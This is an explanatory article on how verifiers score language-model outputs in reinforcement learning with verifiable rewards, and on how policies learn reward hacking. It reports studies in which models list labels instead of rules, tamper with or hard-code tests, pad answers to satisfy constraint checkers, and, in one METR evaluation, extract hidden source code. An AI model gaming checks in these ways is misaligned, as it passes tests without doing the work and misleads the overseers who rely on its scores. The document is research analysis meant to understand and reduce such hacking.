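# String-match and reasoning verifiers in reinforcement learning, and the problem of reward hacking

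## Verifiers, rewards and the two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model attempts each problem several times, an automatic checker called the verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the accepted attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of how it trained a family of open models. The method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model that learned to reason at length from these rewards.

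In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a check, which costs little and needs no human labeller. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that researchers have also widely assumed the check is hard to cheat.

But a verifier is a program, sometimes another language model, and it makes mistakes. A policy can learn to trigger those mistakes, so that its training reward rises while it gets no better at the intended task, or gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. The obvious remedy is a more accurate verifier, and ByteDance's model report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) gives an accuracy of about 99 percent for one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It is much less clear how useful that figure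 is for planning a training run.

### From verdict to update

A training step begins with a batch of problems, each with a reference answer. The policy writes several rollouts for every problem. In the first training run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, a step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all. For mathematics, the policy has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where code can find it. The verifier then compares that answer with the reference and returns 1 or 0.

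A reward of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. The algorithm needs a baseline: how well does this policy usually do on this problem? Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, trains a separate network to estimate that, often one about as large as the policy. DeepSeek researchers dropped the extra network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO the baseline is simply the average reward of the rollouts for the same problem. Each rollout receives an "advantage":

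A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four rollouts and the verifier accepts the first, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average to 0.1875, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. So the accepted rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Code that divides by three instead of four when it averages the squares arrives at 1.5 and −0.5.)

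The update then raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. To keep the policy from changing too much, a clipping rule limits how far any one rollout can move it in a single update, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. Because the whole rollout gets one verdict, every token (a word or piece of a word) in it gets the same advantage, so the decisive step in a proof and a harmless false remark two lines earlier both get 1.73.

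An accepted rollout gets a larger advantage when acceptances are rarer in its group. If the verifier accepts a share p of the group, the formula reduces to √((1 − p)/p) for an accepted rollout. A single accepted rollout in a group of 16 therefore has an advantage of about 3.87, compared with 1.00 when the verifier accepts half the group. When the verifier accepts all of the rollouts or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, so ByteDance's engineers filter such problems out of the batch.

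The formula doesn't take into account whether a rollout is actually correct. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, and the accepted rollout gets the same advantage of 1.73 that a correct one would have got. Gupta and Joshi describe this as a general property of GRPO, which amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. The effect is worst on hard problems, where a policy may produce 16 wrong rollouts and the verifier accepts one of them. That rollout gets an advantage of 3.87, and the group has no correct rollout to compete with it.

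Rejecting correct answers also harms training. Suppose two of the four rollouts are correct, but the verifier rejects one because its answer is in an unexpected format. With accurate verdicts, both correct rollouts would have an advantage of +1. Instead, the accepted one has an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected one has −0.58, the same as the incorrect rollouts, so the update makes a correct solution less likely.

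### Counting the mistakes

These two mistakes have standard names, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define in a few words each. A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Here is how an invented verifier might do on 1,000 responses, of which 400 are correct:

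| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 360 | 40 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Incorrect responses | 6 (false positives) | 594 | 600 |

People often confuse the measures that can be calculated from this table. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, 6 of 600, or 1 percent. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, 40 of 400, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 360 of 366, or about 98 percent. Recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts, 360 of 400, or 90 percent, which equals 100 percent minus the false-negative rate. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 95.4 percent.

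Precision can be a misleading measure of a verifier because it depends as much on the responses as on the verifier. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 responses to much harder problems and only 20 are correct, it accepts 18 of the correct ones and about 10 of the 980 incorrect ones. Its precision drops from 98 percent to about 65 percent. During training, the policy changes all the time, and so does the mix of responses it produces. The error rates can also change if the policy starts to write responses that the verifier handles badly.

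The counts also don't show which responses the verifier misjudges, and this matters a great deal in training. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), different patterns of error slowed learning, made it plateau or caused it to collapse, and the overall error rate was a poor predictor of which outcome occurred.

Counting errors requires first deciding whether a solution is correct whenever its final answer is right, or only if its reasoning is also sound. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) labelled solutions by their final answers, but they called a solution that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning a false positive. Someone who cares only about the answer would count that solution as a success.

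Such solutions are fairly common. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had people check each step of several models' correct-answer solutions. For one model, trained only on final-answer matches and using majority vote to choose its answers, 19.8 percent of those solutions contained at least one wrong step. The estimate falls to 7.9 percent if both readers had to agree on the mistake and rises to 31.7 percent if one was enough. Even at the lowest figure, a perfect answer check would have rewarded a good deal of bad reasoning.

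### Two meanings of "step-wise"

A natural response is to ask for a step-wise verifier, but that term can mean two different things.

The term "reasoning verifier" can refer to two kinds of model. One is a reasoning answer judge, a language model that writes out its own reasoning before deciding whether two final answers agree. The other grades each step of the policy's solution, and researchers call it a process reward model or step verifier.

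A short problem shows how far apart they are. What is 16/64, if the reference answer is "1/4"? One rollout divides top and bottom by 16, gets one quarter, and reports "0.25". Another notices a 6 in the numerator and a 6 in the denominator, strikes both out, and reports "1/4". The second method is nonsense, and it happens to work for these numbers. If each kind of verifier does its job as designed, the verdicts are these:

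| Verifier | What it takes as input | Valid division, answer "0.25" | Struck-out sixes, answer "1/4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string match | The two answers | Rejects | Accepts |
| Reasoning answer judge | The problem and the two answers | Accepts | Accepts |
| Step verifier | The problem and every step of the solution | Accepts | Rejects the cancellation |

The reasoning judge corrects the false negative in the third column, as would better matching code that converted fractions and decimals to a common form. It does not change the result in the fourth column, where its verdict is correct if only the final answer counts. More reasoning would not help there, because the cancelled sixes are not in the judge's input.

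ByteDance's verifiers belong in the second row. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that the simpler one receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns yes or no. It sometimes accepted 2<sup>19</sup> and 524288 as a match and sometimes rejected them, though they are the same number. The reasoning version analyses the similarities and differences between the two answers, and its verdicts are consistent. It is a real improvement at comparing answers, but the 99 percent is not evidence that a model can check the steps of a solution, which is the task of a different kind of verifier.

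The step verifier that Uesato and colleagues built predicts, after each step, whether the solution is correct so far. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so different parts of one rollout can have different advantages. The step that cancelled the sixes could then lose credit while the rest of the solution kept it. However, the grades come from a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on such grades can exploit systematic quirks in them without reasoning any better. Whether a step verifier is safer than string matching is therefore an empirical question, which the table above can't answer.

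### The order of events

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models as verifiers to score whole solutions to grade-school word problems, and used the scores to pick the best of 100 attempts. Step-level supervision followed in 2022 and 2023. In November 2024 *Tulu 3* replaced the learned reward model with a verification function for mathematics and for instructions that code can check. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* used rule-based rewards for all its reasoning tasks, on the grounds that neural reward models, whether they grade outcomes or steps, are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Three months later ByteDance returned to language models as answer judges, one of which reasoned before giving its verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier that reads a whole proof without a reference solution, lists the problems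 it finds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Answer matching was not enough for this work because a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning, and a proof may have no final answer to match.

The different kinds of verifier overlapped in time rather than progressing from crude matching to careful checking of steps. The 2021 verifiers learned from labels that came from comparing final answers. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues tried three signals on one dataset: exact matching, a reward model trained on final-answer labels, and a reward model trained on human labels for the steps. GRPO, which many people now associate with rule-based rewards, was first used with learned reward models, while the paper that gave RLVR its name used PPO. DeepSeek ruled out neural reward models for reasoning in January 2025, but by November it was training against one for proofs.

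A single project can also use several kinds of verifier. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for one set of factual questions, a library that tests mathematical expressions for equivalence, a small language model as judge for trivia and medical questions, and test cases for programs. The choice depends more on the form of the answer than on which verifier is most advanced.

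DeepSeek's worry about learned verifiers had a precedent. Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier to choose among many attempts at each problem, and found that results improved up to about 400 attempts, then began to get worse. They attributed the decline to a large enough search eventually turning up solutions that fool the verifier. This happened without training a policy against the verifier, just by selecting the attempt it scored highest.

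## What counts as reward hacking when answers can be checked

Failures like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw were already familiar from games and robotics, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to define them formally.

Their definition needs two rewards. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one that training pays. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

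J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

A proxy reward can be incomplete without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. This proxy is hackable because the robot earns more for the result the owner values less. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but the proxy isn't hackable because the robot can't increase its reward by leaving the house in a worse state.

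This only works because the robot has a short list of fixed plans. A language model picks its words at random, with probabilities that training can shift by any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For example, suppose a verifier also accepts one wrong response to a problem. Policy A answers correctly half the time and otherwise writes something the verifier rejects. Policy B never answers correctly but writes the accepted wrong response 60 percent of the time. Going from A to B raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 and cuts correctness from 0.5 to zero.

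By this standard practically every real verifier is hackable, even one that is 99.9 percent accurate, so the label doesn't help in choosing between them. The choice should depend on whether training actually gets from A to B. Skalse and colleagues make the same reservation, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Correct responses and accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the definition to a verifier that can only accept or reject. The proxy is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and the true reward is the share that are correct. Accepted responses are either correct or accepted errors, another name for false positives. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, which Moya and colleagues assume for simplicity, then

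correctness = acceptance × (1 − error share)

where the error share is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Here is an invented training run, measured on 100 responses at each point:

| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Middle | 80 | 55 | 25 | 31% |
| End | 95 | 40 | 55 | 58% |

In the first half of the run, the error share nearly doubles, but the policy also solves more problems than before, so this isn't yet reward hacking. It becomes reward hacking in the second half, when the verifier accepts more answers even though fewer are correct.

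Moya and colleagues used a small language model to produce an extreme case of how far a verifier's reward can diverge from a reward for correct answers. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint that had the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of responses were correct. The researchers had designed the task to be hacked and had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included copied hints, so these results can't be used to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

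Researchers disagree about how far performance has to fall to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the trained policy to perform worse than the policy it started from. If the invented run had ended with 52 correct responses instead of 40, it would still have declined since the middle of training, but it would not count as hacking under this definition. The usual, broader definition also counts a stall. It is more useful to someone paying for the training run, because a stall means that the extra reward came with no improvement in performance.

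### Sorting the cases

All of these definitions need a true reward, and the verifier can't supply it. Somebody has to decide what the reward was for. The struck-out sixes in 16/64 were an error only if the designer wanted sound reasoning, and the same test sorts the other common cases:

| Accepted response | Designer wants a right result | Designer wants sound work too |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Correct | Accepted error |
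| Right answer from wrong reasoning | Correct | Accepted error |
| Empty response that a judge accepts | Accepted error | Accepted error |
| Wrong code that passes thin tests | Accepted error | Accepted error |
| Tampering with the test harness | Accepted error, unless the result is right anyway | Accepted error |
| Right answer, reformatted for a strict checker | Correct | Correct |

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses at random gets the reward a quarter of the time, while one that answers "I don't know" never does. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a more capable form of guessing on science benchmarks, where models guess a candidate answer and then check whether it fits. The paper conjectures that RLVR encourages this habit, because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. It reports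 no training experiment to support this. Guessing and checking is still a legitimate way to solve a physics problem if only the answer matters.

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking for medical question answering. It counts a response as hacking if the model reveals its answer early without detailed reasoning or puts its reasoning outside the required tags, even if the diagnosis is correct. This definition is reasonable if a doctor has to read the reasoning, but odd if nobody will.

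Wrong code that passes its tests is an error under either column, but it needn't involve exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on thin tests. The wrong solutions that passed looked like real attempts at the problem, were there from the first steps and did not become more common, so they were false positives but not reward hacking. In tampering, by contrast, the policy interferes with the check itself. Some researchers call this reward tampering and distinguish it from other kinds of gaming, while Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

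Reformatting answers to suit the verifier is usually harmless. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that rule-based verifiers struggle with variations in units, such as "3 hours". A policy that learns the expected format will get more reward without solving anything new. But the higher reward can hide a decline in correctness. Suppose a policy solves 80 problems in 100 and the verifier rejects half of its correct answers for their format. After training, it solves 60, all in the right format. The reward has risen from 40 to 60 while correctness has fallen from 80 to 60, even though the verifier never accepted a wrong answer. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, which rules this case out.

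### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

A checker can be right about everything it checks and still reward the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and gives each train's direction. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car."

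The same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing a model's rule with a reference answer would not work well. The verifier instead applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every label is correct, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification. A model can pass by listing the labels: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on. These labels are correct, but the task was to find the underlying pattern, and the list can't be used to label a new train.

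To catch the lists, Helff and colleagues check each answer a second time, on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but keeps its colour, length and other properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because the copy has no train 0. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails on the copy.

They gave several models 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four tiers of difficulty, with one attempt per puzzle. These are some of the results on the hardest tier. The last column adds the genuine solutions and the shortcuts, to show roughly what the original check alone would have reported:

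| Model | Genuinely solved | Shortcuts (of 250) | Original check would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 (0.4%) | about 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 (23.6%) | about 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | about 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 (73.6%) | about 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 (2.8%) | about 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | about 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | about 1% |

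On the original check, the weakest of OpenAI's three GPT-5 reasoning models comes out well ahead of the strongest.

Some of the shortcuts were just lists. Others named particular cars but were written as rules, so a quick reader might mistake them for real solutions. More computation at answer time led to more shortcuts. When Helff and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its shortcuts across all tiers rose from none to 32 to more than 80.

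Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, because none of the other models they tested produced any. I put less weight on that comparison than they do. GPT-5 nano accounts for about three quarters of all the shortcuts, GPT-5 produced only four in 1,000 puzzles, and two of the three Olmo models produced none despite going through RLVR. OpenAI's training methods are also presumed rather than known. The two larger Olmo models make a cleaner comparison, because Olmo 3.1 had the same set-up as Olmo 3 but longer reinforcement learning. The number of shortcuts rose from zero in Olmo 3 to 13 in Olmo 3.1, which is a suggestive but small increase.

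The training experiment is much better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in two runs of about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. In one run, the original check supplied the reward, and they also recorded the stricter check as an oracle reward. The two rewards, each with a maximum of 10 points, moved together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept climbing while the oracle reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the stricter check supplied the reward, and the gap stayed near zero throughout.

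The oracle reward stalled instead of falling, so this is reward hacking in the wider sense. The comparison covers one kind of puzzle and one model size, and the stricter check closes only one loophole. A rule that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars would still pass after the names were changed, even though it would merely list the trains. Comparing the results of these two checks could not reveal such a rule.

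### Hacking inherited from training examples

The policy in the train puzzles could only write an answer, but coding models often work with files, sometimes including the files that test their work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in a small environment where the policy must combine given numbers arithmetically, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The policy writes its solution into one file, and a second file tests that solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A policy can get the proxy reward without the true reward by changing the problem or interfering with the test, and the paper counts each such response as a hack.

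Eight models were first trained directly with reinforcement learning. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game, even though all eight could have used the loophole.

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, so Khalifa and colleagues tried that next. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept the ones that passed the test. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter kept any cheats that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of the 15,599 remaining examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

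This was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack before, do so during reinforcement learning. They still showed almost no hacking after fine-tuning, but they hacked in 80 to 90 percent of responses at their peak during reinforcement learning and in over 96 percent in the final evaluation. Performance on the real task got worse as hacking increased, so this also meets the strict definition. Llama 3.1-8B almost never hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

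The behavior also spread to other problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, and showed them up to three tests per problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model flagged as cheating rose from 3 percent to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly for hard-coding the expected answers. These figures are approximate because the monitor's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial. The monitor had to find signs of an exploit to flag a solution. Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones was not enough, since an ordinary bug can produce the same result.

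When they removed the hacked examples before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any method they tried. Removing them requires a trusted check, but only once, on a fixed set of examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used the same environment with hacks in 10 percent of the demonstrations, and a policy trained only on the proxy again quickly learned to exploit it.

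### One model, three measurements

The choice of definition affects published measurements as well as training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

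| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most.

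METR's definition depends partly on how the task is worded. If the instructions don't forbid looking at the source code, it is harder to say that a model cheated by looking. METR believes the wording also affects how often models cheat. A developer writing a reward for a coding task has to decide before training starts whether looking at the source code counts as cheating.

### The view that verifiable rewards can't be hacked

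In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that RLVR trains against "objective (non-gameable)" reward functions, and that this is why developers could run it for so much longer than earlier kinds of fine-tuning. This makes sense because a learned reward model is only an approximation, and the longer a policy trains against it, the more of its flaws the policy finds. A program that compares two numbers gives the same result throughout training.

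But a program can consistently check the wrong thing, as in the train puzzles. Instruction following is a more practical example. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines checkers that test whether a response obeys a stated constraint but not whether it answers the request. Asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, one model returned little more than the numbers 0 to 4 and received full credit. Across five model configurations, training on such checks raised the average constraint score from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. A language model rated the quality, so the ratings contain errors, but they fell in all five configurations.

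Some claims can also be checked in only one direction. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model asked whether a program is buggy. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the answer. No set of tests can confirm that a program is correct, so if the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, it is also rewarded for that answer when the tests miss a bug.

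I think *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, is right that verifiable rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". Khalifa and colleagues chose a coding environment partly because they think matching final answers in mathematics is so close to the true objective that it leaves no loophole. That is plausible if only the answer matters and the matching code judges it correctly, but false if the goal is sound reasoning, because a correct guess earns the same reward as a valid derivation.

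## Matching the final answer by rule

Matching code has to find the answer in a long response, clean it up and parse it before comparing it with the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a popular open-source checker, extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard mathematical form and compares that form with the reference. Simpler checkers skip the conversion and compare the cleaned-up text. An error at any of these steps can cause the checker to mark a correct answer wrong.

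### From response to verdict

Models usually put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which they write most of their mathematics. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, a function finds the last `\boxed{}` in the response and counts opening and closing braces until they balance. A search that stopped at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. If the response ends before the braces balance, the function returns nothing, so there is no answer to compare.

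Some checkers try other rules when a response has no boxed answer. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* looks for the phrase "answer is" and, if that is missing, takes the last number in the response. If a response ends "it takes 180 minutes, which is 3 hours", the last-number rule extracts 3, which doesn't match a reference answer of 180.

Being too strict about the format can be just as bad. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, used to require one exact closing sentence around the answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the company regraded all 3,751 models with its new checker, the average model gained 61 correct answers out of 1,324. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put their answers in boxes, which the old code couldn't read.

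Once it has an answer, the checker strips spaces, formatting commands and often units. Then it tries one or more comparisons. Here is how three pairs of equal answers do:

| Reference and answer | Compare as text | Compare as numbers | Compare as expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 0.5 | Different | Equal, if the code can evaluate a fraction | Equal |
| 2<sup>19</sup> and 524288 | Different | Fails, unless the code can evaluate a power | Equal |
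| 3 hours and 180 minutes | Different | Different (3 and 180) | Different, unless the code converts units |

Any checker that does arithmetic can easily handle the first pair, but it isn't always obvious whether a checker does arithmetic. TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, checks math answers by symbolic comparison if Math-Verify is installed and by plain string comparison if it isn't. The same training script could therefore accept 0.5 on one computer and reject it on another.

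For the second pair, the checker needs a parser, which turns the text of an expression into something a computer can calculate with. Math-Verify uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to test whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero. ByteDance's simpler language-model judge was inconsistent on this pair, while a parser gives the right verdict every time, provided it recognises the expression. It may not always do so. For example, Math-Verify's LaTeX extraction only works on text inside mathematical delimiters such as dollar signs, so it misses a bare "x = 1".

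Math-Verify fails on the third pair because it drops units, so "10 cm" becomes 10. A table of unit conversions would fix this, but whether other answers match the reference depends on the question. In one example from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the question asks for an angle, the reference is π/4, and a rule-based checker rejects 45°. In another, the reference is the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the checker rejects n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same quantity written out.

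Two Math-Verify settings reject some correct answers to make the reward harder to game. By default, Math-Verify rejects the answer 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2), although it accepts (1, 2) when the reference is 1 < x < 2. Hugging Face explains that a policy asked to solve an inequality might otherwise learn to get the reward by copying the inequality from the question. For training, it also recommends switching off the automatic repair of malformed LaTeX, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX to get the reward.

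### Why DeepSeek chose rules

With so many ways to lose a correct answer, it may seem odd that DeepSeek used rules for all its reasoning tasks. Besides the risk of reward hacking, *DeepSeek-R1* gives a practical reason: retraining a neural reward model would take more computing power and complicate the training process. (DeepSeek also tried step verifiers, and gave them up.)

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes code that matched answers with references for 26,000 mathematics questions, ran programs against tests, and checked the format of responses. These checks don't need a model in GPU memory, but they can be slow, so DeepSeek ran them while the hardware was generating and scoring other responses.

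DeepSeek still used learned judges for some tasks. It used two neural reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on general questions that no rule could grade. It also collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for a later round of fine-tuning, and for some of these its own language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the answers with the references. DeepSeek was worried about a policy repeatedly earning rewards from a learned judge, but here DeepSeek-V3 only selected which examples to keep.

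Gupta and Joshi consider rules a sound choice because, at similar error rates, accepting wrong answers harms training more than rejecting right ones. It still matters how many right answers the rules reject.

### Measured recall

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three common checkers on a fixed set of responses. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

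The Verl checker comes with a training framework of the same name. It mostly compares strings and can't interpret LaTeX as mathematics. The Qwen-Math checker, from the team behind the Qwen models, can do this, and so can Math-Verify. These are their recall figures on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1:

| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
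|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Average of these four | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

The 86 percent average and the 78 percent on Skywork-OR1 are both results for the Verl checker, though people often quote them as if they described rule-based checking in general. The two checkers that can parse LaTeX wrongly reject about half as many correct answers as Verl does. On general science, which here includes subjects like physics and finance, all three reject at least 40 percent of the correct answers, so better LaTeX handling isn't enough.

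Precision was about 99 percent or higher on all the mathematics tests, and 98 percent for Math-Verify on general science. This is partly because a strong model wrote the responses, and precision would probably be lower with a weaker one.

Recall, however, was lower on stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92 percent on the two R1-style reasoning models in the study and was considerably higher on the two weaker models. The researchers' explanation is that strong models solve complex problems that weak ones can't, and the rules misjudge more of those answers. If so, the rules could reject more and more of a policy's correct answers as it improves during training, but this comparison is between different models and doesn't follow one policy over time.

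### What the rejected answers contain

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how many of a rule-based checker's rejections were wrong. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and graded them with Prime Verifier, which handles some equivalent LaTeX expressions. It rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two other language models both judged 87,000 of these (38.5 percent) correct, and a manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found only one mistake.

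The 38.5 percent is the share of *rejected* responses that were correct, although the paper's own abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected, must be much lower. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million. If nearly all of them contained a boxed answer and the checker was right about those it accepted, then about 861,000 were correct and the checker rejected 87,000 of these, or roughly 10 percent. This is a rough estimate, but Gupta and Joshi cite a separate test on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

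The most common cause of correct answers being rejected was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. In one data source, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct. Xu and colleagues then built a small language model that rechecks rejected answers.

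### The same answer in four configurations

An audit that constructs its own answers doesn't need a language model to label them. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, so a checker that rejects one of these rewrites is wrong. The audit also included changes that do alter the value, and collected 307,420 verdicts in all.

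| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up code descended from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Text, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

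Much of the trouble has trivial causes. Both Math-Verify configurations accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when a full stop follows. The two configurations disagree on 49.9 percent of the pairs, even though they use the same library. The checker in the second row failed by crashing, running out of time or otherwise returning no verdict, and never rejected an equivalent answer. The policy still loses its reward if the training code counts a missing verdict as zero.

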